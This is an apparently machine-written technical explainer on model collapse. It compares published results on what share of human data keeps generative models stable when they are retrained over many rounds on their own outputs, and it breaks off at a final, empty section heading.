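# How much human data keeps a model stable when it is repeatedly retrained on its own outputs

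## Retraining in rounds, and how the human share is counted

A generative model produces text, images or other data resembling the examples in its training set. Developers can add some of that output to the training set for the model's next version, and repeat this with each later version. This creates a feedback loop in which one version's mistakes enter the next version's training data. Researchers have studied how much human-made data each round of training needs to stop these mistakes from building up. Their published answers range from "any fixed share above zero" to "nearly all of it", mostly because they asked different questions about different ways of arranging the data.

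Developers retrain this way partly because they want more data than people have made. Xie and Hu (2026), in *Reviewing Model Collapse and Countermeasures*, describe a shrinking pool of training data, which developers top up with synthetic (model-generated) data. *A Theoretical Perspective* (2025) describes high-quality human data online as nearly depleted. The size of the shortage is open to dispute. Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues (2025), in *Position*, cite an estimate of about a quadrillion tokens (word fragments) of available text, compared with the 15 trillion that Meta used for Llama 3.

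*Self-Consuming Generative Models Go MAD* (Alemohammad, Casco-Rodriguez and colleagues, 2024) gives reasons besides scarcity for training on synthetic data: convenience, the lack of examples in fields such as medicine and geophysics, and the protection of private records. Some retraining loops take place after a model's main training run. In *Learning from Synthetic Data without Model Collapse in Iterative Instruction Tuning* (2026), researchers generate new instructions in each round, attach verified answers, add them to all the data collected so far, and fine-tune the same base model on the full set.

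Other loops arise unplanned because developers scrape training data from the web, which now contains generated material as well as human work. Alemohammad's group showed that LAION-5B, an image collection used to train the Stable Diffusion image generator, already contained pictures from several earlier generators. Paying people to write may not solve the problem. In *Large Language Models Suffer From Their Own Output*, Briesch, Sobania and Rothlauf (2023) cite evidence that workers on Amazon's Mechanical Turk use language models to do their tasks.

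The worry that models degrade when retrained on their own outputs took shape in 2023, when Martínez and colleagues retrained image generators this way and saw the variety of the pictures shrink. That year, a team led by Ilia Shumailov wrote of "model collapse" in a preprint, and Alemohammad's group compared the problem to mad cow disease. *Scientific American* soon warned that generated text, "even in small quantities, eventually becomes poisonous" to a model, and the *Wall Street Journal* repeated a comparison to inbreeding. In July 2024 *Nature* published *AI models collapse when trained on recursively generated data* (Shumailov, Shumaylov and colleagues, 2024), which included an experiment in which the team fine-tuned a small language model on its predecessors' output. Gerstgrasser, Schaeffer and colleagues (2024) replied in *Is Model Collapse Inevitable?* that the alarming results depended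 on throwing the human data away.

### One loop, step by step

Briesch and colleagues trained a small language model on 10,000 true logic expressions, such as "not (True and False)". They then sampled 10,000 new expressions from the model at a temperature of 0.8 (a setting below 1 makes likely outputs more likely and rare ones rarer). They made a new training set from some combination of the new expressions, older ones and the originals, and trained another model on it from scratch. Each cycle of training, sampling and mixing is a round, and they ran 50 rounds.

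A short program generated the original expressions in this experiment. In this literature, "human" or "real" data often means only data from the original source. Gerstgrasser and colleagues, for example, used children's stories written by GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 as their real text. Such experiments do not test whether the resulting percentages apply to human writing.

Researchers also differ in where they start each round of training. Briesch and colleagues train each model from scratch. In *On the Stability of Iterative Retraining of Generative Models*, Bertrand, Bose and colleagues (2023) start from the previous version's parameters, which keeps each model close to the last.

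Shumailov and colleagues trace the errors in such a loop to three sources. A finite sample can miss rare items, the model may be too simple to represent the data, and the training procedure may settle on a poor fit. Hardt (2026), in *Retraining Seeks Stable Signals*, works out what happens when none of these errors occurs, so that each new model reproduces its training mixture exactly. Let *a* be the fraction of the mixture that comes from the human source, P* the human distribution, and P_t the model's distribution after round t. Then

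P_{t+1} − P* = (1 − a)(P_t − P*).

With a human share of one half, every round halves the gap between the model and the human source. With a share of one tenth, 90 percent of the gap remains after each round, so the gap takes 22 rounds to fall below a tenth of its starting size. With no human data the gap never changes. Real loops add new error in every round, so stability depends largely on whether the human data removes error as fast as sampling and training add it.

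### Five arrangements of the data

Under *replacement*, developers discard each round's training data and train the next model only on its predecessor's output, so they use human data only to train the first model. Alemohammad and colleagues treat this as a worst case. Schaeffer and colleagues object that, in practice, the internet's existing data remains available after a model is trained.

Developers can instead keep a *fixed human dataset* and reuse it in every round alongside synthetic data from the latest model. Bertrand and colleagues study this arrangement. He, Xu and Cheng (2025), in *Recursive Learning Without Collapse*, point out that the loop can never contain more information about the human source than the fixed dataset does, because every synthetic item derives from that dataset.

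*Fresh human data* lifts that ceiling because developers collect new human items for each round, as a company does when it scrapes the web again. He et al. add a legal reason to study this case. California's privacy law lets users ask platforms to keep their personal information only for a limited time, so last year's dataset may no longer be available.

Gerstgrasser and colleagues study *accumulation*, in which developers keep the original human data and every synthetic batch since. If each synthetic batch is as large as the human data, the human share of the pool is one half after one batch and one tenth after nine, and it keeps falling towards zero. The training set and the computing bill also grow every round. Kazdan, Schaeffer and colleagues (2024), in *Collapse or Thrive?*, therefore examine *accumulation with a fixed training budget*, where the pool keeps growing but each model trains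 on a subset of constant size. Their models' error on unseen real data rose faster than under full accumulation but more slowly than under replacement, and it usually levelled off.

Turgeman and Tirer (2026) combine these arrangements in *Model Collapse Is Avoidable Even as Real Data Vanishes*. They add both fresh human data and synthetic data to an accumulating pool, and assume that the developer cannot tell them apart. Of these set-ups, this is probably the closest to ordinary web scraping, although their theory covers only a Gaussian (bell-curve) model.

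### Counting the human share

The human share, *a*, is the fraction of a round's data that is human. Few papers report it in that form. Bertrand and colleagues use λ for the number of synthetic items per human item, which gives a = 1/(1 + λ). Hardt uses λ for the synthetic fraction, as do Xie and Hu. Alemohammad and colleagues use it for a setting that controls how much of a model's natural variety they keep when they draw samples. So λ = 1 means half human data in one paper, no human data in another and unbiased sampling in a third. Turgeman and Tirer use α for the synthetic fraction, while *Towards Theoretical Understandings of Self-Consuming Generative Models* (2024) uses it for the human fraction.

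| Source | Symbol | What the symbol counts | Human share *a* | Examples |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bertrand and colleagues | λ | Synthetic items per human item | 1/(1 + λ) | λ = 1/2 is two thirds; λ = 1 is one half; λ = 9 is one tenth |
| Hardt; Xie and Hu | λ | Synthetic fraction of the training mixture | 1 − λ | λ = 0.9 is one tenth |
| Briesch and colleagues, growing dataset | λ | Synthetic fraction of the newly added data | 1 − λ, of the new batch | λ = 0.9 is one tenth |
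| Turgeman and Tirer | α | Synthetic fraction of the new batch | 1 − α, of the new batch | α = 0.9 is one tenth |
| *Towards Theoretical Understandings of Self-Consuming Generative Models* | α | Human fraction of the training mixture | α | α = 0.1 is one tenth |

Even a correct conversion can overstate the human share. In another arrangement, Briesch and colleagues hold the dataset at a constant size, keep 90 percent of it each round and replace the rest with new synthetic data. They write this as λ = 0.1, which looks like a human share of 90 percent. But after the first round the part they keep is already partly synthetic, so the original data makes up about 35 percent of the set after ten rounds and about half a percent after fifty.

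### The batch and the pool

Under accumulation, "10 percent human" can describe the new batch or the whole pool. Suppose a developer starts with 1,000 human items and in each round adds 100 human and 900 synthetic ones. Every new batch is 10 percent human, but the pool is 55 percent human after one round, 19 percent after nine and about 11 percent after 99.

To measure how strongly the fresh human data corrects the model, which neither figure does, Hardt divides the number of fresh human items by the size of the whole pool. In the example, this quotient falls from 5 percent in the first round to 1 percent in the ninth and 0.1 percent in the 99th. Substituting it for *a* in the formula above shows that keeping old synthetic data slows the correction. After nine rounds, about 82 percent of the model's original gap remains, compared with 39 percent if the developer had trained each model on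 the latest batch alone. The gap is roughly proportional to the number of rounds raised to the power −0.1, so halving it takes about a thousand times as many rounds.

The same quotient determines the outcome in Turgeman and Tirer's Gaussian model, which includes sampling error. They multiply each batch's human share by the batch's weight in the pool and add up the products over all rounds. The model converges to the human distribution if and only if that sum grows without limit, which it does for any fixed batch share above zero. With batches of equal size, the sum stays finite if the human share falls as 1/t in round t, because the products then shrink like 1/t².

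### What counts as collapse

In its broadest sense, model collapse is the loss of the human data distribution over rounds of retraining. Shumailov and colleagues define it as a degenerative process in which each generation's output pollutes the training set of the next. They write that in early collapse the model loses information about the tails of the distribution, where the rare items are. In late collapse the output bears little resemblance to the original distribution and often varies much less.

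Other researchers use the term "model collapse" differently. Schaeffer and colleagues found eight definitions in 28 papers. Three concern average error on human data: it rises catastrophically, rises at all compared with training on human data alone, or rises without limit. Four concern what the model produces: variety shrinks towards nothing, distinct types of output disappear or blur together, rare items vanish, or the model produces things that the human source never would. The last concerns scaling: extra data no longer improves the model at the expected rate.

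These differences have led researchers to read the same graph in opposite ways. Alemohammad and colleagues trained a series of face generators on a fixed set of photographs plus a growing pool of synthetic faces. The Fréchet Inception Distance, which measures how far generated images are from real ones, doubled by the fifth round and then levelled off. Alemohammad and colleagues counted this as collapse because the score had got worse, while Gerstgrasser and colleagues took the levelling off as evidence that accumulation avoids collapse.

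Later work has added more definitions. He and colleagues define collapse as long-run error that stays above some floor however large the first human dataset was. *A Probabilistic Perspective on Model Collapse* (2025) defines it by what almost certainly happens in a single sequence of training runs, on the grounds that nobody can afford to train a large model many times and average the results. At the end of 2025 the field still had no general definition, according to *Epistemic diversity across language models mitigates knowledge collapse* (2025). Schaeffer and his co-author Sanmi Koyejo also helped write both of the accumulation papers described above, which may affect their judgement of which scenarios are realistic, but their count of definitions does not depend on that judgement.

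### Five questions behind a "required share"

A researcher who reports a required share of human data may be answering any of five questions, and the answers can differ even for the same retraining loop. The following sections cover each question in turn.

1. Does the error stay bounded? This is Gerstgrasser and colleagues' test. Accumulation passes it in their linear model even though the human share of the pool falls towards zero.
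2. Does the model return to the human distribution? This asks for more, since an error can level off well above zero. Turgeman and Tirer's condition on fresh human data answers this question.
3. Does mixing beat human data alone? Kazdan and colleagues found that it depends on how much human data there is. When they had little, a small amount of synthetic data reduced the error. When they had plenty, any amount increased it.
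4. Does more data still help? Dohmatob and colleagues, whom Schaeffer and colleagues quote, conclude that mixing generally cannot prevent collapse unless the synthetic part shrinks to a vanishing proportion. Answers close to "nearly all of it" come from this kind of work.
5. Do rare outputs survive? Average error can hide their loss. When Gerstgrasser and colleagues trained face generators on accumulating data, the error rose only slowly and the faces still varied in major features such as gender, but the later models no longer seemed to produce details such as glasses.

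## Why reusing human data pulls the model back: the stability theorem

Bertrand and colleagues proved that, in a loop that reuses a fixed human dataset, small errors die out over the rounds if the first model is good enough and the human share of each round's training set is high enough. Their condition requires a human share above two thirds when the model can fit the human data perfectly, and up to 80 percent when it cannot. Both numbers come from a conservative step in the proof, and much smaller shares also keep the loop stable under the theorem's assumptions.

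### One round as a map

A generative model's behaviour depends on its parameters θ, which are the weights in a neural network or the mean and variance in a Gaussian model. The theorem covers models trained by maximum likelihood, which means choosing the θ that gives the training data the highest average log-likelihood (the logarithm of the probability that the model assigns to an item).

In each round, the developer draws λ synthetic items per human item from the current model θ, then looks for new parameters θ′ that maximise

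(average log-likelihood of θ′ on human data) + λ × (average log-likelihood of θ′ on data from θ).

Bertrand's group write the result as G(θ) and call the process iterative retraining. It applies the map G repeatedly, starting from a model trained only on human data. Their first theorem leaves out sampling error by taking both averages over entire distributions, as if the developer had unlimited human and synthetic data.

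Let θ* be the parameters with the highest average log-likelihood on the human distribution. They give the best model in the class, although if the class is too simple, even this model will miss some features of the human data. θ* maximises the human term by definition, and it also maximises the synthetic term when the synthetic data comes from θ*, because no other model gives that data a higher average log-likelihood. So θ* is a fixed point of G for any λ, which means that if the loop reaches θ*, it stays there.

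A fixed point can still be unstable. Real training never lands exactly on θ*, because optimisation is imperfect and computers round numbers. The loop therefore starts with a small error, and the theorem concerns whether retraining shrinks or amplifies it.

### How an error passes from one round to the next

For a model near θ*, the error after a round is roughly the previous error multiplied by J, the derivative of G at θ*. With a single parameter J is just a number, and the error dies out if J lies between −1 and 1. Write *h* for the sharpness of the likelihood's peak on human data, and *s* for its sharpness on data from θ* itself. A sharp peak means that even a small change in the parameter makes the model fit noticeably worse. Then

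J = λs / (h + λs).

The synthetic data passes on the current model's error, so λs appears in the numerator. The human data pulls the new model towards θ*, which adds *h* to the denominator and makes the fraction smaller.

With many parameters, J becomes a matrix, the Jacobian. Bertrand and colleagues derive it as (I + λA⁻¹B)⁻¹λA⁻¹B, where I is the identity matrix, A is the matrix of second derivatives of the log-likelihood on human data, and B is the corresponding matrix on the model's own data. If the model class can match the human distribution exactly, both kinds of data have the same distribution, so A equals B. The Jacobian then multiplies every error by λ/(1 + λ). This is the synthetic fraction of the training set, 1 − a, which is also the factor in Hardt's formula.

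Most models cannot match the human data exactly, so the proof needs a limit on how far A and B can differ. It uses three quantities:

- α measures how sharply the human log-likelihood peaks at θ*. If α is large, moving the parameters in any direction soon worsens the fit.
- ε is the distance between the best model and the human distribution. The proof uses the Wasserstein distance, the least average distance that probability has to move to turn one distribution into the other.
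- L describes how smoothly the log-likelihood's curvature varies across the data. If L is small, similar items give similar curvature.

The difference between A and B can be no larger than L times ε. Dividing by α compares this mismatch with the strength of the human data's pull. Theorem 1 states that if

λ(1 + Lε/α) < 1/2,

then J shrinks every small error, and a model that starts close enough to θ* converges to it.

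If the best model matches the human data perfectly, ε is zero and λ must be below one half. This means fewer than one synthetic item for every two human ones, so the human share of the training set must exceed two thirds. That threshold rises to three quarters when Lε/α is one half, and approaches four fifths as Lε/α approaches 1. It goes no higher because the proof also requires Lε to be smaller than α, to show that each round of training has a single solution near θ*.

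Bertrand and colleagues use 1/2 in both the theorem and its proof, but their concluding section gives the condition with 1 instead, which would allow a human share of just over one half.

### What the theorem assumes

The theorem applies to parametric models trained by maximum likelihood. Bertrand's group counts normalizing flows, variational autoencoders and diffusion models among these, although the last two usually maximise an approximation to the likelihood. All three are common designs for image generators.

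The first model must also start close to θ*. The theorem guarantees that some region around θ* is safe but doesn't give its size, so a developer cannot use it to check whether a particular model starts close enough. Turgeman and Tirer call the result local for this reason. Bertrand's group speculate that extra assumptions would tie the size of the region to ε.

A third assumption is local strong concavity, meaning that the human log-likelihood curves downwards in every direction around θ*. Many neural networks violate this. In a network with standard ReLU units, for example, doubling the weights entering a unit and halving those leaving it does not change the output. The likelihood is therefore flat along that direction, which makes α zero. The proof does not cover such networks, though the theorem may still roughly describe how they behave.

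The theorem also requires the developer to continue training from the previous version. It assumes that when several sets of parameters fit a round's data equally well, training finds the set closest to the last model. A model trained from scratch in every round could settle on a different peak of the likelihood. Alemohammad and colleagues trained their face generators from scratch, with a human share that fell from round to round, and concluded that a fixed set of photographs does not prevent collapse. Bertrand and colleagues instead take their theorem to suggest that a loop can be stable without fresh human data. Both results can be right because they concern different loops.

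Even where all the assumptions hold, calculating the share of human data that the condition requires depends on the values of L, ε and α. The paper does not estimate these for any of the image generators it tests, so the exact share required for a particular network is unknown, though the condition never requires less than two thirds.

### Limited data

Theorem 1 assumes unlimited samples. For a developer with *n* human items, Bertrand and colleagues also assume that training on limited data brings the parameters close to the values unlimited data would give. They allow for two errors in each round. The optimisation error comes from imperfect training, and they consider it usually negligible. The sampling error shrinks in proportion to 1/√n, so four times as much data halves it. They acknowledge that the assumption is fairly strong, because guarantees of this kind usually concern a model's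 average loss, not its parameters.

Theorem 2 then limits how far the model can be from θ* after *t* rounds. With high probability,

distance ≤ (optimisation error + sampling error) × (1 + ρ + ρ² + … + ρᵗ) + ρᵗ × initial distance,

where ρ is a number below 1 by which each round multiplies the existing error. The last term is what remains of the initial error, and it fades away. The first term is the error that the rounds themselves add. Each round contributes a new error while shrinking all the earlier ones, so the total levels off instead of growing with every round.

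The level depends heavily on ρ. The sum in brackets approaches 1/(1 − ρ), which is 1.5 when ρ is one third and 10 when ρ is 0.9. So a loop with little human data can be stable and still settle much further from θ* than one with a lot of it.

The limit keeps rising, though very slowly, as the number of rounds *t* grows, because more rounds mean more chances of an unlucky sample. The sampling error in the formula contains the square root of a logarithm of *t*, so with typical constants, going from 10 rounds to 1,000 raises the limit by about 30 percent. The proof also requires errors small enough that the model never leaves the safe region around θ*, because it applies the shrinking factor in every round.

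### Testing the threshold on a Gaussian mean

A very simple model shows how much human data such a loop really needs. Suppose the human data has mean μ, and the model is a Gaussian with a fixed variance, so that its only parameter is its own mean θ. Maximum likelihood sets the new mean to the average of the training data. With λ synthetic items per human item and unlimited samples, that average is

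(μ + λθ)/(1 + λ).

Subtracting μ shows that each round multiplies the error by λ/(1 + λ). This fraction is below 1 for every finite λ, so any fixed human share above zero brings the model back to the human mean.

| Human share of the training set | λ | Error left after one round | Rounds needed to halve the error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two thirds | 0.5 | 33% | 0.6 |
| One half | 1 | 50% | 1 |
| 10% | 9 | 90% | 6.6 |
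| 1% | 99 | 99% | 69 |

Theorem 1 covers none of these rows, even though the example satisfies its assumptions. The curvature of this model's log-likelihood is the same for every data item, so L is zero and the condition reduces to λ < 1/2. The guarantee therefore applies only when the human share is above two thirds. At exactly two thirds, the loop still removes two thirds of the error in every round, and recovery slows gradually as the share falls further.

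Only a loop with no human data fails to recover, and it deteriorates when samples are limited. Bertrand and colleagues prove that a Gaussian trained only on its own output gradually loses all of its variance if the variance is also free to change.

### Where the one half comes from

The gap between the theorem and the example arises in a single step. Write *m* for λA⁻¹B, which equals λ in the Gaussian example. The Jacobian is then m/(1 + m), and the proof expands it as a series:

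m − m² + m³ − m⁴ + …

The signs alternate, so the terms partly cancel. To get a limit that works for matrices, the proof takes the size of each term and adds them all up:

m + m² + m³ + m⁴ + … = m/(1 − m).

This total is below 1 only when *m* is below one half. At λ = 1/2, the true value in the Gaussian example is one third, but the proof's upper limit is already 1. So in this example, the two-thirds figure comes entirely from ignoring the minus signs.

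Bertrand and colleagues call the condition sufficient but leave open whether anything like it is necessary. The only requirement they can show to be necessary is that λ be finite. Their image experiments, covered in a later section, gave mixed results at a human share of one half.

### Later proofs

Three of the original five authors soon narrowed the gap. Ferbach, Bertrand and colleagues (2024), in *Self-Consuming Generative Models with Curated Data Provably Optimize Human Preferences*, keep the same Jacobian and the same assumptions but estimate its size differently. Instead of expanding a series in λA⁻¹B, they measure how far A⁻¹B is from the identity matrix. That distance is at most Lε/α, so it is small whenever the best model fits the human data well. Their condition is

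λ < α/(2Lε), with Lε < α.

The better the model class fits, the more synthetic data this condition allows. With a perfect fit it allows any amount.

| Lε/α (mismatch between best model and human data) | Human share required by the 2023 condition | Human share required by the 2024 condition |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | above 67% | any share above zero |
| 0.1 | above 69% | above 17% |
| 0.5 | above 75% | above 50% |
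| just below 1 | up to 80% | up to 67% |

The original theorem shows that the model's parameters converge, whereas Ferbach and colleagues show that the distribution of its outputs converges to that of θ*, which is closer to what a developer cares about. Their limit on the rate of recovery is exact for the Gaussian mean, where it gives λ/(1 + λ). Their result still applies only near θ*.

Any fixed human share above zero is enough to keep the model stable, given unlimited samples and a start close enough to θ*. The Jacobian supports this conclusion, which is stronger than the one either paper draws from it. In the one-parameter formula, λs/(h + λs), the assumptions make *h* positive, and the sharpness *s* cannot be negative because θ* is the best possible fit to its own data. The fraction is therefore below 1 for every finite λ, however poorly the model class fits the human data. With many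 parameters, the same argument shows that all the eigenvalues of J lie between 0 and 1, so small errors eventually die out, although they may grow for a few rounds first.

A poor fit can still slow the recovery. If the likelihood is one and a half times as sharp on the model's own data as on human data, and the human share is 10 percent, the error takes 9.7 rounds to halve instead of 6.6. The mismatch here is at least 0.5, so the 2024 condition would guarantee stability only above a human share of 50 percent, and the 2023 condition only above 75 percent.

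Gillman, Freeman and colleagues (2024), in *Self-Correcting Self-Consuming Loops for Generative Model Training*, loosen the original condition in another way, by supposing that the developer can correct the synthetic data before training on it. In their idealised version, the corrected data is a blend of one part from the current model and γ parts from θ*. The 1/2 in the condition then becomes (1 + γ)/(2 + γ). With no correction, γ is zero, which gives the original theorem. If the model class fits perfectly, an equal blend (γ = 1) lowers the required human share from two thirds to 60 percent, and stronger correction lowers it towards 50 percent.

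That last figure is again conservative because of the method of proof. Under perfect correction, every synthetic item comes from the best model, so a single round of training would return the model to θ* with any mixture of human and synthetic data. Gillman and colleagues still require a human share of at least one half because their proof builds on the original limit for the Jacobian. Developers do not know θ* and can only approximate such a correction, for instance by running generated human movements through a physics simulator.

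### Old outputs and other models' outputs

The theorems above assume that all synthetic data comes from the latest version of one model. If developers also keep older outputs, the human data can stop pulling the model back. Ferbach and colleagues consider a loop that trains on the human data and the output of every earlier model, with fixed relative weights. With unlimited samples, the model stops changing after the first round that mixes human and synthetic data. The new model is the best fit to both that mixture and its own output, so adding its output to the mixture doesn't change the model.

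Suppose the first model's mean is off from the human mean by 1, and the developer mixes its output equally with human data. The next model's mean is off by 0.5, and so is the mean of every model after it. To keep the error shrinking, the developer must give the older outputs less weight relative to the human data, or discard them, as in the loop Bertrand and colleagues study.

Outputs from other models can move the fixed point itself. *Stability and Diversity of Networked Self-Consuming Generative Ecosystems* (Wei, Zhang and Zhang, 2026) extends the Jacobian analysis to groups of models that train on one another's data. For a single model, the paper's condition reduces to λ < α/(2Lε), the same as in the 2024 proof. In a group, the condition allows less synthetic data when the models' errors affect one another more strongly.

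They also work through an example with two models. Each has its own source of human data, one with a mean of 1 and the other with a mean of −1, and takes all its synthetic data from the other model. The update is the same as for the Gaussian mean, except that each model averages its human data with the other model's output. At a human share of one half, every round halves the distance to the fixed point, so the pair is stable. But the means settle at 1/3 and −1/3, so the models lose two thirds of the difference between their sources. The same update gives means of 1/2 and −1/2 at a human share of two thirds, and about 0.05 and −0.05 at 10 percent.

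## Sampling error over many rounds

A perfectly fitted model retrained only on its own output would never change if each round used unlimited samples. Real batches are finite, so each new model also learns the random quirks of its batch. *A Probabilistic Perspective on Model Collapse* identifies the randomness added in each round as the main reason error grows in such loops. The amount of harm depends on which data the developer keeps and whether new human data keeps arriving.

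### A Gaussian trained on its own output

Suppose a developer fits a one-dimensional Gaussian to *n* human items, draws *n* new items from it, fits the next Gaussian to those alone, and repeats. Suresh, Thangaraj and Khandavally (2024), in *Rate of Model Collapse in Recursive Training*, write each round as two updates:

new mean = old mean + a random step with variance σ²/n

new variance = old variance × a random factor

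Here σ² is the current model's variance. The random factor averages exactly 1 and typically differs from 1 by about √(2/*n*), which is 14 percent when *n* is 100.

Each round multiplies the variance by a factor that averages 1, but repeated multiplication shrinks the variance in a typical run. For example, a rise of 14 percent followed by a fall of 14 percent leaves 98 percent of the original. A typical run loses about 1/n of its variance per round, where n is the number of items per round. With 100 items per round, the standard deviation (the square root of the variance) falls to a tenth of its original value after about 460 rounds. The average variance over many runs stays constant only because the variance grows enormously in a few of them.

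Bertrand and colleagues had already shown that the variance shrinks to zero. Suresh and colleagues gave an explicit upper bound on how long this takes, which grows in proportion to the batch size *n*. Under this bound, with batches of 100, at least 95 percent of runs have lost nine tenths of their standard deviation after about 2,100 rounds.

The mean also drifts. Its steps get smaller as the variance shrinks, so it eventually settles, but nothing draws it back towards the human mean. In 25 runs that Suresh's team plotted from the same starting point, the standard deviation always tended to zero and the means settled at different values. A typical mean ends up roughly one original standard deviation from the human mean, because each step has variance σ²/n and the steps remain sizeable for about *n* rounds. Larger batches slow this drift without reducing its eventual size.

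According to Shumailov and colleagues' collapse theorem, as Kazdan and colleagues restate it, the expected distance between the model and the human distribution grows without limit. Each run can still settle down, because the few runs in which the variance grows also take very large steps and dominate the average.

With a million items per round, the standard deviation of a typical run would take about 4.6 million rounds to fall to a tenth of its starting value. Suresh's team conclude that collapse from sampling alone could be very slow if developers fit their models nearly optimally. So when a large model deteriorates within five or ten rounds, the cause is probably something else, such as imperfect training or having too many parameters to estimate accurately from even a large batch.

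### Why accumulation bounds the error

Gerstgrasser and colleagues studied the effect of keeping old data in linear regression, where a model predicts a number from a weighted sum of inputs. In each round, the developer uses the latest weights to label a new batch of examples, adds random noise to the labels, and fits the next model. If each new batch replaces the old data, every round adds the same amount of expected squared error, so the hundredth model has 100 times the expected error of the first.

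Accumulation makes each new batch matter less. Take the simpler task of estimating a mean, and suppose the pool already contains *i* − 1 equal batches with average *m*. The developer draws batch *i* from a model with mean *m*, so the batch's average is *m* plus some sampling noise *e*. The average of the enlarged pool is then

m + e/i.

Only the noise moves the estimate, and the older data dilutes it by a factor of *i*. Later batches are centred on the shifted estimate, so the shift persists but does not grow. Squaring it gives a contribution proportional to 1/i², and the contributions add up to

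1 + 1/4 + 1/9 + 1/16 + … = π²/6 ≈ 1.645.

The error therefore never exceeds 1.645 times that of the first model, which used only human data.

The table compares accumulation with replacement and with an intermediate arrangement that Gerstgrasser's group credits to Dohmatob, Feng and Kempe. In this intermediate arrangement, the developer trains on as much data as under accumulation, but all of it comes from the latest model. Errors are multiples of the first model's expected squared error.

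| Model in the sequence | Human share of the accumulated pool | Error: accumulation | Error: growing, all-synthetic batches | Error: replacement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100% | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 2 | 50% | 1.25 | 1.5 | 2 |
| 10 | 10% | 1.55 | 2.9 | 10 |
| 100 | 1% | 1.63 | 5.2 | 100 |
| 1,000 | 0.1% | 1.64 | 7.5 | 1,000 |

Larger training sets slow the growth of the error considerably. But if the sets grow only in proportion to the number of rounds, the developer must also keep the old data to bound the error.

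The ceiling on error holds even as the human share of the pool falls to zero. The amount of human data still matters because it determines the first model's error, and the ceiling is a multiple of that error. Accumulation preserves the first estimate but doesn't improve it, so a developer who starts with too little human data keeps a poor model.

Kazdan and colleagues worked out the limit for a one-dimensional Gaussian whose variance can also change. If every batch has *n* items, the expected variance settles at

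σ₀² × sin(π/√n) / (π/√n),

where σ₀² is the human variance. The variance that the model loses equals the expected squared error of its mean. With 100 items per batch, the model keeps 98.4 percent of the human variance on average, and with ten it keeps 84 percent. For large *n*, the loss is close to π²/6 divided by *n*, which is the regression result again.

Dey and Donoho (2024) proved in *Universality of the π²/6 Pathway in Avoiding Model Collapse* that the same ceiling applies to many other statistical models. Their theorem covers exponential families, which include the normal, binomial, Poisson and gamma distributions. It also covers generalised linear models, such as linear and logistic regression. It holds whether the developer fits these models by maximum likelihood or by most other methods that minimise a total loss over the data, including the sample median.

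The ceiling corresponds to an efficiency of 61 percent, meaning that however many rounds pass, the model is at least as accurate as one trained only on that share of the original human data. Under replacement, the hundredth model's efficiency is 1 percent.

The theorem assumes that the human data comes from the chosen family of models, that batches are equal in size, and that each is far larger than the number of parameters. Dey and Donoho note that the top layer of most modern networks is a generalised linear model, but they assume that this layer's inputs follow a fixed, known distribution. In a full retraining loop the lower layers also change, so the 61 percent figure does not apply to a whole network.

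They also simulated accumulation with a fixed training budget. After 100 rounds, they could not tell whether the error had levelled off or was still rising slowly.

### Fresh human data in an unlabelled pool

To improve on the first model, the developer needs new information about the human source. Turgeman and Tirer's unlabelled pool receives some in every round. The pool starts with a batch of human items. In each later round, every new item comes from the human source with probability *a* and otherwise from the current model. The developer then fits a multivariate Gaussian to the whole pool.

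Let *a*ₜ be the human share of the batch in round *t*, and let *w*ₜ be the fraction of the enlarged pool that this batch makes up. As in Hardt's formula, and apart from sampling noise, each round multiplies the existing error by

1 − aₜwₜ.

The error shrinks to zero if these products *a*ₜ*w*ₜ have an infinite sum, but if the sum is finite, the factors approach 1 so quickly that some of the original error never disappears. Sampling noise doesn't change this, because the squared noise from all later batches adds at most as much as the first model's error, and the human data gradually removes this noise too.

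Turgeman and Tirer proved that the same dividing line applies to the mean, the covariance (the multivariate version of the variance) and the whole fitted distribution, so either all three converge to the truth or none does.

Any fixed human share meets the condition, because with equal batches *w*ₜ falls roughly as 1/t, and the sum 1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + … grows without limit. Turgeman and Tirer also tested four shares that fall towards zero.

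| Human share of batch *t* | Share in round 100 | Share in round 10,000 | Products behave like | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1/t | 1% | 0.01% | 1/t² | Finite sum; some error remains |
| 1/√t | 10% | 1% | 1/t^1.5 | Finite sum; some error remains |
| 1/ln(t + 2) | 22% | 11% | 1/(t ln t) | Infinite sum; converges |
| 1/ln ln(t + 16) | 64% | 45% | 1/(t ln ln t) | Infinite sum; converges |

In the 1/√t case, the total number of human items still grows without limit, reaching about 200 full batches after 10,000 rounds. A model fitted to those items alone would recover the human distribution, but in the unlabelled pool the synthetic items outnumber them too heavily for the model to do so.

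With no fresh human data, the expected squared error of the mean stays between one and two times that of the first model. This bound agrees with the π²/6 result but applies to batches of any size.

### The change of rate at one half

Convergence may be too slow to be practical. For a fixed human share *a* and equal batches, Turgeman and Tirer calculated how fast the mean-square error (the expected squared distance between the estimated and true means) falls as the pool size *N* grows. Averaging reduces sampling noise at the usual rate of 1/N, while the human data reduces inherited error at a rate of 1/N^(2a). The slower process determines the overall rate, and the two are equally fast when *a* is one half.

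| Human share of each batch | Mean-square error falls like | Growth in the pool needed to halve it |
|---|---|---|
| Above 50% | 1/N | 2 times |
| 50% | (ln N)/N | slightly more than 2 times |
| 25% | 1/N^0.5 | 4 times |
| 10% | 1/N^0.2 | 32 times |
| 5% | 1/N^0.1 | about 1,000 times |
| 1% | 1/N^0.02 | about 10¹⁵ times |

At 10 percent, this agrees with the thousandfold figure that Hardt's formula gave earlier for halving the gap, since halving the gap quarters its square.

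A 1 percent share of human data is enough for convergence in theory but useless in practice. Schaeffer and colleagues put all available text at about 10¹⁵ tokens, so a developer who began with a handful of examples would run out of text before halving the error once.

A human majority restores the normal rate, but the error is still larger than with an all-human pool of the same size. The recursion behind the theorem implies that the ratio of the two errors approaches 1/(2a − 1), where a is the human share. This ratio is 2 at a human share of 75 percent and 5 at 60 percent. The rate changes at a share of one half, but quality doesn't jump suddenly there.

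When the human share is low, the error rises before it falls. In Turgeman and Tirer's simulations, which started with 20 human items and added ten items per round, this happened whenever the human share was below about 35 percent. The mean-square error rose by 25 percent at a share of 10 percent and by 62 percent at a share of 1 percent. At 10 percent, it began to fall before the pool passed 110 items, but at 1 percent, the pool would have to reach roughly tens of trillions of items before the error returned to its starting level. An experiment with only a few rounds could therefore show the error rising steadily even though the loop eventually converges.

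The theorem gives the rate only for the mean. In the simulations, which ran for 100,000 rounds, the covariance followed the same pattern.

### Discarding old batches

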